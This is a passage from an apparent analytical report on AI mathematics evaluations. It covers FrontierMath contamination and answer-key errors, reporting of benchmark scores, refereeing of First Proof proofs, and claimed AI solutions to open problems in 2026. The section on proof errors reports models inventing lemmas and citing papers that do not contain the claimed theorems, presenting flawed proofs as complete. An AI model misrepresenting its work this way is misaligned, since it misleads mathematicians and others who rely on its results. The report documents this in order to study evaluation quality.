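| Model | Solved, of the 28 OpenAI had | Solved, of the 20 held out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro, two runs combined | 3 (11%) | 5 (25%) |
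| GPT-5.4 Pro | 7 (25%) | 11 (55%) |

Epoch AI reported the GPT-5 Pro results in October 2025. GPT-5 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro both did better on the problems OpenAI had never seen than on those it had access to. If the two groups of problems were equally hard and access made no difference, a gap at least as large as GPT-5 Pro's would occur by chance about 25% of the time, and one at least as large as GPT-5.4 Pro's about 7% of the time.

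These samples are too small to rule out a modest benefit from access. Suppose a model could solve 30% of the problems in both groups without access, but access raised its score to 50% on the 28 problems. A standard significance test would detect that difference less than a third of the time. Epoch would need about 90 problems in each group to detect it 80% of the time.

We also don't know whether the two groups are equally hard. If the held-out problems are easier, that could hide a real benefit from access. Epoch could check this with models from Anthropic and Google, whose developers had access to neither group. If those models also did much better on the 20 held-out problems, that would mean those problems are easier, and OpenAI's models would show a smaller gap between the groups than the other models if they had benefited from access.

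### Errors in the questions and answers

Both the o3 dispute and the hold-out comparison depend on the benchmark marking answers correctly. Epoch AI has greatly revised its estimate of how many problems contain errors. In its early description of FrontierMath, it reported that second reviews of a random sample had found errors in about 1 in 20 problems. In October 2025, it knew of uncorrected errors in only 2%. In May 2026, it announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The final figure, in June, was 42%.

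Of the 300 problems in Tiers 1-3, Epoch AI corrected 123 and removed five. Of the 50 in Tier 4, it corrected 12 and removed seven. If the error rate was the same throughout, the second reviewers had caught only about one error in eight. But the early sample may have contained fewer faulty problems, and the final count may include less serious faults. Reviewers can miss errors because checking a research-level problem properly can mean solving it again.

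Scores rose on the corrected version, partly because it had fewer problems. GPT-5.4 Pro had solved 18 of the 48 private problems in Tier 4, or 38%. If none of the seven removed problems was among those 18, the same solutions would give it 18 out of 41, or 44%. Scores from before and after June 2026 are therefore not comparable, even for the same model and set-up. The ranking of models stayed similar because the faults affected all of them.

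An AI-assisted review may also be better at finding some errors than others. A model can spot a faulty answer key by solving the problem and getting a different result, but it will miss the error if it makes the same mistake as the problem's author. Such a review would therefore find more of the errors that had lowered models' scores than of those that had raised them. Epoch's human review should have caught cases where the AI flagged a correct answer as wrong, but it would not necessarily have found errors that the AI missed.

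The audit also makes the hold-out comparison harder to interpret. At least a third of the original Tier 4 problems were faulty. If most of the faulty problems were among the 28 that OpenAI had, that alone could explain why GPT-5.4 Pro scored lower on those 28.

Epoch AI had already corrected a few problems one at a time. In January 2026, it found a fault in the program that marked one Tier 4 problem and another in the statement of a second problem. Epoch re-marked the recorded answers to the first problem, and five OpenAI configurations gained a point. The second problem had to be run again with the corrected wording, which Epoch did only for models that had scored above 10% on the tier. The corrections raised GPT-5.2 Pro's score by about four percentage points because it solved both problems. Any lower-scoring model that could have solved the corrected second problem received no credit for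 it.

A model can lose a point for a correct answer when a problem is misstated. One of the public problems differed slightly from what its author intended, and several models gave 281718171540, the correct answer to the problem as written.

### Failed connections and runs by hand

Scores also depend on how testers treat failed connections. With Google's Gemini models, Epoch AI retried at least ten times before marking a problem wrong. With Grok 4 on Tier 4, it wanted results quickly and did not retry. xAI, which makes Grok, paid for that evaluation, but Epoch kept control over what it published. In ordinary runs, Epoch leaves a small number of problems with failed connections unscored, and in November 2025 it raised the allowed share to 2%.

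To keep the problems secure, Epoch ran the Chinese model DeepSeek V3.2 through Fireworks, an American hosting company, rather than DeepSeek's own service. The connection failed so often that Epoch tested only a random sample of 100 problems from Tiers 1-3 and retried each until it finished. Retrying avoids marking a failed connection as a wrong answer, but the smaller sample makes the score less precise.

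Connection failures lower a strong model's score more than a weak model's. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 21 of 290 problems to them and scored 10%. At the rate it achieved on the others, it would have solved about two of the 21, adding less than one percentage point to its score. A model that solves 90% of problems would lose more than six points from the same number of failures. Connection failures that hardly affected scores in 2025 could therefore change the order of the leading models in 2026.

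When a model has no programming interface, testers have to use its web app. In October 2025, Epoch AI tested GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and Grok 4 Heavy on Tier 4 by pasting in a simple prompt and marking the answers by hand. All three could search the web and run code. Epoch considers web search legitimate, since the problems are not public and mathematicians also look up papers. GPT-5 Pro scored highest, by only one problem over Deep Think.

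When a model is tested in a web app, the developer controls the tools and can add instructions that the tester does not see. GPT-5 Pro was run once in the app and once on Epoch's scaffold, which is not enough to tell whether these differences affected its score.

### Late 2026: smaller gaps and moving numbers

The three leading models of September 2026 scored so high on Tier 4 that a gap like o3's was hardly possible. OpenAI reported a score of 97.6% on the corrected version when it announced GPT-6 Astra. It listed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 87.8%, which agrees with the 88% that Epoch had reported in June. The 87.8% may not be a separate measurement, because OpenAI usually takes its competitors' scores from published leaderboards, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*.

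Forlini compared archived copies of the announcement and found that some scores had changed within hours. The table also includes a later version of the page and shows the percentages as numbers of problems, on the assumption that they refer to the 41 private problems in Tier 4.

| Version of OpenAI's page | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 September, 2:23 pm | 97.6% (40) | 83% (34) | 87.8% (36) |
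| 3 September, after 5 pm | 97.6% (40) | 80.5% (33) | 78% (32) |
| 4 September | 97.6% (40) | 83% (34) | 83% (34) |
| Later version | 97.6% (40) | 83.0% (34) | 87.8% (36) |

Astra's lead over Fable 5.1 therefore varied between four and eight problems, depending on when someone read the page. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points with the exact version of the model, the scaffold and the run, and that it had made fixes so the numbers would be its best estimates. That could explain why measurements of Fable 5.1 differed, but not why OpenAI preferred one to another. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy pointed out that a company can quickly rerun a test under different conditions to get a more favourable number.

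Even a lead of four problems is weak evidence on its own. Suppose Astra solved everything that Fable 5.1 solved and four problems more. If each model had been equally likely to be the one that solved each of those four, one model or the other would have solved all four 12.5% of the time. Epoch's index of mathematical ability, which combines several benchmarks, is further evidence for Astra's lead. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra set a record of 170 points on it.

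Astra's score is also better evidence about access than the earlier comparison. Epoch removed seven problems from Tier 4, so at least 13 of the 20 held-out problems remain. If Astra solved 40 of the 41 private problems, it solved at least 12 of the held-out ones. Access to the solutions cannot explain those successes unless OpenAI has since gained it.

Large gaps still occur on other benchmarks. The ARC Prize Foundation tested Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. Forlini reports that the model scored 99.9% with a particularly powerful scaffold and 63% with the standard one. That gap is more than twice as large as o3's, but it is much easier to explain because the same organisation obtained both scores and published the reason for the difference.

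### What a score report should state

To reproduce a score, another tester needs to know everything in the set-up that could change it. The table lists the main items and applies them to the 97.6% score in OpenAI's announcement of Astra.

| What a report should state | What the announcement states about the 97.6% |
|---|---|
| Benchmark version and number of problems | "Tier 4 (v2)", but not the number |
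| Exact version of the model | GPT-6 Astra, either in OpenAI's research environment or through its public interface, but not which |
| Reasoning effort | The best score at any setting, but not which setting that was |
| Prompt, scaffold and tools | Nothing |
| Limits on tokens, time and cost | Nothing |
| Number of attempts, and how the final answer was chosen | Nothing |
| Failed runs and how they counted | Nothing |
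| Who ran and marked the test | Not clear for this score |
| The developer's funding of the benchmark and access to it | Nothing |
| Margin of error | Nothing |
| Changes since publication | Nothing |

A developer that runs a model at several reasoning-effort settings and reports the best score benefits from luck as well as from finding the right setting. If a model had a 90% chance of solving each of 41 problems at every setting, the best of four runs would average about 95%. The real effect is probably smaller, because a model solves most problems either nearly always or nearly never, but it is still an advantage over any competitor whose score comes from a single run.

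OpenAI explained another score on the same page more clearly. It listed GPT-5.6 Sol at 5.5% on a cybersecurity test and said in a footnote that the test's 300-turn limit had held the model back. At similar settings, with fewer runs hitting a limit, Sol scored 11.5%, so the lower score is partly a result of the limit.

Epoch publishes its FrontierMath prompt, token limits, tools and code, along with a log of changes to the benchmark. Outsiders still could not repeat the whole test, because the problems are private. With the same models and enough money, they could repeat Adamczewski and Bloom's test, which uses open problems that anyone can look up.

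## Proofs judged by mathematicians

A model can give the right answer for a wrong reason, and only someone who reads the argument will notice. One problem in the second round of First Proof, the project that tests AI on research problems with unpublished solutions, was to determine whether heat in a rod under constant random disturbance can have more than one long-run statistical equilibrium. GPT-5.5 Pro correctly answered that it can't. But *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model's proof misquoted a known result, treating it as true for every starting point when it holds only for almost every one. This gap is fatal because a second equilibrium could consist entirely of the exceptional starting points. All three referees rejected the proof, although a benchmark that checks only final answers would have given it full marks.

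Human graders had seen the same weakness in easier problems. In *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues had experts grade models on the six proof problems of that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about 25% and every other model less than 5%. A common fault was assuming that a pattern found in small cases always holds. IMProofBench, a private benchmark, later tested models on research-level mathematics. *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) explains that a program can mark some of the benchmark's subquestions but that experts still have to check the proofs. In the benchmark's first results, GPT-5 gave fully correct proofs for 22% of 39 problems.

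### Ten lemmas open to anyone

On 5 February 2026, eleven mathematicians published ten questions from their own research, mostly lemmas from larger unfinished works. Each had a proof of roughly five pages or less that had never been online. Anyone could try the questions until the organisers released the proofs at the end of 13 February. Under the rules, an AI was not supposed to rely on humans for mathematical ideas, but nobody checked this, and there was no formal grading.

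The organisers had tried many of the questions on GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think. They gave each model one attempt, without follow-up questions, and expected that more interaction would produce better answers. These public models proved two of the ten lemmas.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported more. OpenAI ran an internal model that was still in training, and Google DeepMind ran two versions of its research agent Aletheia with different base models. The table gives OpenAI's own estimates and the majority view of the experts Google DeepMind consulted.

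| Problem | OpenAI's internal model | Aletheia A | Aletheia B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | First thought correct, then withdrawn | Correct | Correct |
| 4 | Probably correct | No answer | No answer |
| 5 | Probably correct | Correct | Misread the question |
| 6 | Probably correct | No answer | No answer |
| 7 | No claim | Critically flawed | Correct |
| 8 | No claim | Inadequate | Correct, according to 5 of 7 experts |
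| 9 | Probably correct | Correct | Correct |
| 10 | Probably correct | Correct | Correct |

(Neither company claimed a proof of problem 1 or 3.)

OpenAI withdrew its proof of problem 2 after reading the organisers' commentary and other mathematicians' analysis (*Our First Proof submissions*, 2026). It said the remaining five proofs had "a high chance of being correct", but the company's own estimate is weaker evidence than a verdict from independent referees.

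OpenAI also disclosed a fair amount of human help. Its staff sometimes suggested that the model retry strategies that had looked promising in earlier attempts. After experts commented on some proofs, staff asked the model to expand or clarify them. Staff also passed proofs between the model and ChatGPT for checking and formatting, and for some problems they chose the best of several attempts. The company acknowledged that the process was less clean than a controlled evaluation.

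Google DeepMind gave Aletheia the problem statements unchanged, and no human intervened until it had finished. Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026) report six correct proofs in *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*. That total counts the better of two agents' answers to each problem, which humans chose using their own expertise. Aletheia A had four correct proofs and Aletheia B had five, including the disputed one. At least two academic mathematicians, some of them partly affiliated with Google, assessed the answers to each problem.

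### Four systems under the same rules

For the second round, the organisers ran every system themselves. They accepted only publicly available models and programs that call them, gave each system 24 hours for all ten problems, and allowed no human input during the run. The known proofs could now be up to eight pages long. The referees met at Harvard for two days in June to grade the proofs, which were labelled with random animal names to hide their source.

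A proof passed if the organisers, after reading the referees' reports, rated it essentially flawless or in need of only minor revisions.

| System | Main model | Essentially flawless | Minor revisions | Passed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 2 | 4 | 6 | $3,186 |
| UCLA Moonshot Harness | GPT-5.5 Pro | 1 | 4 | 5 | $4,799 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro with one prompt | GPT-5.5 Pro | 2 | 3 | 5 | $117 |
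| Momus (Princeton) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | 1 | 1 | $1,014 |

Seven of the ten problems received a passing proof from at least one of the four systems. Jiang and colleagues point out that this pooled result is not a 70% score for any single system. Problems 8 and 10 each had at least one attempt that might be repaired with substantial work. No system made substantial progress on problem 4, which is about how maps between four-dimensional boxes stretch areas.

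Momus's result is weak evidence about its design, because it used a different base model from the others and its developers found signs that a timeout or similar fault had corrupted at least four of its calls.

### What the scaffolds added

*ProofCouncil* (Schmitt, Gehrunger and colleagues, 2026) describes an author-and-referee loop like Rethlas, with GPT-5.5 Pro in both roles. The author can also put questions to a council of three models from different companies or ask an agent with computer algebra to test a claim. A proof counts as finished only when the author declares it ready and a referee with no memory of earlier drafts accepts it.

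ProofCouncil passed problems 3 and 5, which GPT-5.5 Pro failed on its own. GPT-5.5 Pro passed problem 6, for which ProofCouncil submitted nothing because errors in OpenAI's service lasted longer than the timeout. The organisers think it plausible that ProofCouncil would otherwise have passed it. They obtained GPT-5.5 Pro's own proof of problem 6 on a separate retry, so it is fairer to compare the two on the other nine problems, of which ProofCouncil passed six and GPT-5.5 Pro passed four.

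That lead is weak statistical evidence. If two equally good systems differ on two problems, one or the other will win both half the time. Still, the costs fit the idea that the loop helps on harder problems. ProofCouncil cost $215 in total on the four problems that both systems passed, and $2,970 on the other five, of which it passed two. GPT-5.5 Pro on its own cost $8 to $16 per problem, whether or not it passed.

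The UCLA system cost 41 times as much as GPT-5.5 Pro alone and passed the same five problems. It did better on problem 8, where the referees saw a possible route to a proof, and worse on problem 10. Each system was run only once, so it is unclear whether the UCLA scaffold adds nothing or whether chance hid a benefit.

*AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) describes GPT-5.5 Pro as several models combined in an opaque framework, so even with one prompt it is not a bare language model. In the organisers' preliminary tests, the contributors had tried their problems on the ordinary GPT-5.5 at its two highest effort settings and on models from Google and Anthropic, with a 30-minute limit. None of these models solved any of the ten problems. GPT-5.5 Pro then passed five, averaging about 39 minutes on the nine problems with recorded times. Some of that difference comes from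 choosing problems that the other models had failed, but the Pro system and the longer runs probably account for much of it.

The third round gave stronger evidence that a scaffold can help or hurt. ProofCouncil solved nine problems, while GPT-6 Astra alone solved seven. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that MerLean, an academic team's scaffold, solved four. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) lists Astra as one of MerLean's two base models, so MerLean solved fewer problems than one of its own models did alone. ProofCouncil's two-problem lead may not come entirely from its design, because it also called the stronger Astra Pro.

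### What the referees disagreed about

The referees mostly agreed on the mathematics but disagreed about how serious a flaw was. ProofCouncil's attempt at problem 8 relied on a fact about matroids, which it presented as a result from the literature. The referees agreed that the fact was probably true but was not in the literature, and that proving it would take substantial work. They debated whether the missing proof called for major revisions or rejection, and the organisers chose rejection.

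Experts had split in the same way in February over Aletheia's proof of a different problem 8, on whether a certain kind of surface made of flat pieces can always be smoothed. None of the seven experts found an error, but most thought parts of the argument were vague, especially where it joins the smoothing at the corners to the smoothing along the edges. Five considered the proof correct and two considered it incomplete. Feng and colleagues concluded that the experts had interpreted "publishable after minor revisions" in different ways.

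The organisers of the second round tried to make that boundary clearer. If a proof contained an error or a gap, they asked referees whether a mathematician in the field could fix it so reliably that nobody would need to review the correction. If so, the proof counted as needing only minor revisions. A correct, comprehensible proof could not be rated lower than that, however bad its writing or citations.

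This second rule mattered for problem 2, a variant of a question about how short a paper Möbius band can be. Richard Schwartz, who contributed the problem, had recently published a solution to the original question. Three systems passed by adapting his argument, and two of them did not cite his paper. ProofCouncil followed the paper line by line in places and kept its labels. The referees said this would probably get a human author's paper rejected at once.

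Changing the pass mark affects the scores but has little effect on the ranking. If only essentially flawless proofs counted, ProofCouncil and GPT-5.5 Pro used alone would tie with two proofs each. If proofs needing major revisions also passed, ProofCouncil would have seven, and GPT-5.5 Pro used alone and the UCLA system would each have six. The stricter standard would be a poor measure of mathematical ability, because several of the minor revisions were for missing citations.

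### The errors they found

AI proofs often covered routine steps in meticulous detail and rushed through the hardest one. GPT-5.5 Pro's attempt at problem 8 was clear until the crucial step, where it gave a vague paragraph about standard arguments and cited several important works that do not support the claim. On problem 4, it quoted a theorem almost identical to the one it had to prove and attributed it to a paper by the problem's contributor, Larry Guth, which contains no such theorem.

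OpenAI's prompt for the test may have encouraged this. In it, OpenAI told the model to "work very hard" and not to return until it had a complete proof, and did not mention the option of reporting partial progress. ProofCouncil made some real progress on problem 4 and stated that it had not proved the result.

Problem 3 shows how an invented lemma can make a weak attempt look stronger than an honest one. Take some independent coins that each land heads with probability p, and give them weights that add up to 1. For which p is the total weight of the heads always at least p with probability at least p, whatever the weights? With three equal weights and p = 0.4, at least two coins must land heads. The chance of that is

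3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ = 0.352,

which is less than 0.4, so p = 0.4 fails. The same three coins rule out every p between 1/3 and 1/2, and two equally weighted coins rule out every p between 1/2 and 1. The hard part is to show what happens up to 1/3. The contributors, Aleksa Milojević and Benny Sudakov, suggest that every such p may work, but their own proof covers only values up to 10⁻⁴⁶.

GPT-5.5 Pro and the UCLA system both claimed to have proved the whole range up to 1/3. Each relied on two lemmas that do not seem to appear in the published sources it cited for them, and the referees constructed a counterexample to one of the UCLA system's lemmas. ProofCouncil proved the inequality only when p is 1/k for a whole number k, and when p is 2/k for k of at least 6, a family that appears to be new. The referees passed ProofCouncil's proof and rejected the other two. A test that only checked answers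 against the suspected range would have ranked both rejected proofs above ProofCouncil's.

Some systems worked on the wrong problem. On problem 4, the UCLA system proved a weaker theorem that follows from standard facts. Momus made up a definition for problem 10, and on problems 1 and 8 it tried to prove the opposite of the truth. Other errors were elementary. For example, Momus began problem 4 with two inequalities that can't hold in general, because doubling every length multiplies one side by 16 and the other by 32.

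The best proofs contained original ideas. ProofCouncil's solution to problem 5, about the randomly disturbed rod, proved a somewhat stronger intermediate result than the contributors had, and all three referees rated it essentially flawless. The contributors had needed four to five weeks and a mix of specialists to solve the problem. In another case, according to Howlett, an AI carried out a strategy the contributors had thought of but found too tedious to pursue.

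### Whether a model can catch its own errors

Aletheia and ProofCouncil both check their work before submitting it, so the experts' verdicts show what such checks miss. Aletheia's final check rejected one proof as wrong and passed twelve, of which the experts accepted nine. Aletheia judged its flawed proof of problem 7 to be fixable and revised it, but the fatal error remained. The proof assumed that if a symmetry swaps the points of a shape in pairs, leaving none fixed, then a quantity called the Euler characteristic must be even. That is true for suitably finite shapes, but the proof did not show that its shape was one of them.

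A system built to find such errors may still need help from someone who knows the field. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* tested a checking agent based on GPT-5.4 on this proof. The researchers first removed a second faulty argument and stated an assumption that specialists take for granted, since the extra argument or the missing assumption could have distracted the agent from the real error.

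ProofCouncil's fresh critics were useful on problem 10. The regular critic, which remembered earlier drafts, accepted intermediate versions seven times, but a fresh critic rejected every one. The referees later agreed that the proof was incomplete. But on problem 8, the fresh critic also accepted the proof with the missing fact about matroids.

Schmitt and colleagues investigated why GPT-5.5 Pro had missed that gap. Given only the submission, the model partly identified the weak point but recommended minor revisions. It changed its verdict to major revisions after seeing the human solution, and it agreed that the central claim was unproved after reading the referees' reports. So it could recognise the gap when it had a correct proof to compare against, but nobody has such a proof for an open problem.

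A critic can also be too strict. ProofCouncil's critic rejected its solution to problem 3 at every stage, though the referees passed it. Schmitt and colleagues count the rejection as a failure, but the critic may have been right, because the problem asks for every p and the solution covers only some.

In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) measured how many of the referees' objections a model can find. They chose 16 second-round proofs on which the referees had agreed. Thirteen of these were flawed, and they contained 24 distinct errors. GPT-5.5 found 54% of the errors when it read each proof as a whole, and 66% when it first rewrote the proof as separate claims, each with its own assumptions, and checked them individually. With either method, about a quarter of the errors it reported did not match any that the referees had found.

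Repeating the check hardly helped when the model read the whole proof, but raised the share from 66% to 71% when it checked separate claims. The model evidently tends to miss the same errors each time, so several approvals from one model are much weaker evidence than the same number of independent approvals. The sample is small. It also excludes proofs on which the referees disagreed, so borderline cases may be even harder.

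Schmitt and colleagues ran ProofCouncil on 30 open problems from researchers, who reviewed 21 of the results. Five were complete solutions and two more looked promising. Two others correctly solved easier versions of the original problems. ProofCouncil's critic works from the same reading of the problem as the model that wrote the proof, so it is unlikely to notice a misreading.

Siege is a proof-writing procedure from Anthropic that runs on Claude Opus 5.5. In the third round, which penalised wrong proofs, it declined five of the ten problems and got three of the other five right. Its readers therefore saw only two wrong proofs, but the proofs it submitted were no more likely to be correct than Astra's.

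### Public models and internal systems

In February the companies reported five or six proofs, while the organisers' tests of public models produced two. Several differences could explain the gap, and more attempts and human selection clearly account for some of it. Choosing between two agents raised Google DeepMind's total from four or five to six, whereas the organisers took the first answer they got.

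Aletheia's scaffold and computing budget probably matter too. Aletheia A used the same base model as the public February version of Gemini 3 Deep Think, but it still proved four lemmas without human help. On problem 7, Aletheia used about ten times as much computing as Google DeepMind had previously seen it need. Two Google researchers also got the public Deep Think to solve problem 10, but they had to pick out its best outputs and combine them.

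OpenAI's internal model may also have been stronger than its public ones. James Lee, a researcher at the company, said it could solve problems 9 and 10 at first and solved at least three more as its training continued. But each new version also made new attempts, and staff were suggesting strategies during this period. OpenAI's account does not give enough information to separate the effects of further training, new attempts and staff suggestions.

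Generous grading is a weaker explanation for Google DeepMind's result, because on five of the six problems every expert accepted at least one of its proofs. It could matter more for OpenAI's result, because OpenAI published its own estimate without a breakdown of the experts' opinions.

The second round suggests that public models closed much of the gap with internal models within months. In June, a public model passed five of ten problems with a single prompt and no human help, about as many as OpenAI had claimed for its internal model in February. The problems were different, so the two totals are not directly comparable, but the June problems allowed longer proofs, and several public models had already failed on them. The organisers excluded internal systems from that round because they wanted to test what mathematicians can use. Howlett reports that OpenAI was the only company that agreed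 to the stricter rules.

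## Announced discoveries and controlled tests on open problems

First Proof's organisers kept AI companies' internal systems out of their second round, but these systems produced several of the best-known mathematical results of 2026. Mathematicians or proof checkers have confirmed that the results are correct, but it is much less clear how many other problems the models failed on, how much computing they used and how much people helped. Epoch AI has built two benchmarks of open problems that measure some of these things under known conditions.

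### The results of May to November 2026

In May, an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture while the company was testing it on a collection of Erdős problems. OpenAI described it as a general-purpose model, with no special training for mathematics and no scaffold for searching through proof strategies.

In July, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, posted a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. If a certain determinant built from a polynomial map's derivatives is a nonzero constant, the map can be reversed near every point, and the conjecture says that another polynomial map then reverses it everywhere. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that Alpöge used Claude Fable 5 on a problem suggested by a colleague, Akhil Mathew. Several mathematicians quickly verified the counterexample, since anyone with computer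 algebra software can calculate the determinant and look for two points that the map sends to the same place.

In August, OpenAI published ten more results from GPT-6 Astra, which was then unreleased. In September, the company announced that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can "blow up": a fluid that starts at rest can reach unlimited speed in a finite time under a smooth outside force. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, announced a stronger result on 20 November. On the same day, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude.

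Two further results came from theoretical computer science. In October, an OpenAI system refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which said that a basic logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time to solve. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a separate refutation, whose core algorithm an internal Claude model found without human input. In November, as Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), both companies released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, the algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, on the same day. It means that no reasonably short series of additions and multiplications can compute the permanent of a matrix, a close relative of the determinant. Both results have proofs in Lean.

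The table compares what is known about how the other results came about.

| Result | System and computing | What people did | Checked by | Prompt published? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit distance (May) | Unreleased OpenAI model, no special scaffold | Tried it on a collection of Erdős problems | Mathematicians, later Lean | No |
| Jacobian (July) | Claude Fable 5, running during a football match | Suggested the problem and put it to the model | Mathematicians | No |
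| Ten results (August) | GPT-6 Astra before release, under $2,000 each | Chose the problems | Lean | No |
| Navier–Stokes (September) | Unreleased OpenAI model, about 10,000 agents for 88 hours | Moved agents between problems and passed on findings | Lean | No |
| Riemann (November) | Claude, over several months | Supplied starting ideas and direction | Lean, with several independent checkers | No single prompt |

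OpenAI did publish its prompt for the cycle double cover conjecture, so withholding prompts is a choice and not a technical necessity.

### How OpenAI's agents reached Navier–Stokes

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes the run in unusual detail. On 1 September, the company heard a rumour that someone had solved two of the seven Millennium Prize problems. It set a new internal model to work on all the open ones and a few other problems. The official statement of the Navier–Stokes problem has four versions. Proving A or B would show that smooth flow never breaks down, and proving C or D would show that it can. OpenAI gave the two possibilities to separate groups of agents, so the prompts didn't reveal which was right. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet.

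OpenAI's staff then made several decisions that probably mattered. They had included some easier problems, one of which was the same question for the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. Nearly 100 agents solved a version of it in about 50 hours. Staff took this as a sign that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target, so they moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems and gave them the Euler solution. Partway through, they also switched to a version of the model that had been trained further. Later they used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful findings from each group and share them with the others, including the group that went on to find the proof. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and check it.

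The follow-up prompts drew on the agents' own work, so the mathematical ideas seem to be the model's. But people decided where to spend the effort, and without them most of the agents might have stayed on problems they couldn't solve.

The Navier–Stokes work used about 130 billion output tokens, 130,000 times what Epoch allows for one attempt at FrontierMath: Open Problems. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars". Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, estimated that the 300 billion tokens used on all the problems would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's prices. At that rate, the Navier–Stokes work would have cost about $6.5 million. The result comes from a single run, so it is unclear whether a hundredth of the money would have been enough.

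### How Alpöge and Claude reached the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis implies very precise estimates of how many primes there are up to a given size. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's account of the long collaboration that led to the proof. Alpöge had the idea of combining two arguments that worked in a simpler "toy setting", and guided Claude to the corresponding situation for the real problem. After that, Alpöge writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof chains together many copies of a construction called a theta lift. Claude suggested making the chain √X links long for a sum of length X, a step that Alpöge expects to astonish other mathematicians.

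Claude had failed to prove the hypothesis in August, though Anthropic reported that it produced a different result as a by-product. Alpöge's guidance may explain the later success, but Alpöge and Claude also had more time and more published mathematics to build on. The timeline in Alpöge's letter starts with a result that OpenAI announced on 6 October. The model may have improved as well. The two attempts differ in too many ways to determine which change mattered.

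The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that, within a day, volunteers compiled the 17 million lines of Lean and used two tools to confirm that the theorem matches the standard library's statement of the hypothesis. They then ran several independent proof checkers on an exported copy, so that no malicious code in the original files could interfere. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, separately compiled all 175,187 files and found that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

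None of this shows which ideas in the proof are new. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that written versions of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages. Rubinstein used three AI systems to help write a guide to the proof. After two days, the guide was 265 pages long and still relied on thirteen unproved hypotheses.

### Five limits of such evidence

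In August 2026, before several of these results, Terence Tao explained why announcements are weak evidence of what AI can generally do. He wrote the claim about AI's ability as a template: some AI tools will, at some expense and with some human supervision, accomplish some research tasks in some fields, with some success rate. People who fill in each "some" differently are making different claims. The template fits both a model that solves one problem in a thousand for a million dollars and a model that solves half of them for ten dollars.

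Adamczewski and Bloom group Tao's criticisms of the public evidence into four limitations: unreported failures, undisclosed costs, human guidance and contamination. They add a fifth, the lack of comparison between models.

Without the failures, they write, announced solutions are "a numerator without a denominator". Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes Noam Brown of OpenAI as saying that the company had tried other major problems in August without success. Brown's disclosure is welcome, but readers also need the number of attempts, because ten successes out of 12 would suggest a far more capable model than ten out of 1,000.

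Published costs can understate what a result took to produce. Willison reports that OpenAI put the August results at under $2,000 each, but did not disclose how many problems it had spent that much on without finding a solution. If there were nine such failures for every success, each result would have cost up to $20,000. OpenAI also calculated the cost at GPT-5.6 Sol's token prices. Astra's own prices turned out to be about twice as high, which would raise the estimate again.

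Human guidance is hard to judge because it takes very different forms, which a label such as "solved by AI" doesn't distinguish. OpenAI's staff mainly directed computing power towards promising problems and shared findings between agents, while Alpöge contributed mathematical ideas.

An open problem has no published solution for a model to copy, but the model may still have seen much of the work towards one. In the Navier–Stokes case, that work may even have been private. According to Willison, Alpöge and Buckmaster had spent almost a year on related problems, making heavy use of Claude and Codex. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before it was public. It cannot rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, but thinks this is unlikely. It also says its proofs differ significantly from theirs.

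When a company announces what its newest model has done, it usually hasn't run older or rival models on the same problem, so readers can't tell whether the ability is new. The Exponential Time Hypothesis and VP ≠ VNP are partial exceptions, since models from two companies settled both, though in different set-ups.

These limits make it very hard to estimate how often a model would succeed on a problem someone else chose. They don't weaken the evidence that AI can solve famous open problems, because one valid proof is enough to show that.

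### FrontierMath Erdős

Thomas Bloom chose the 68 conjectures in the FrontierMath Erdős benchmark from the 652 Erdős problems then open on his website. He had criticised people for using the whole site as a benchmark, because many of the problems AI had solved were obscure and needed only small changes to known techniques. He therefore picked problems that seemed difficult and interesting, and for which a human's solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives Bloom's rough estimate that AI had solved only three to five Erdős problems of this calibre by August.

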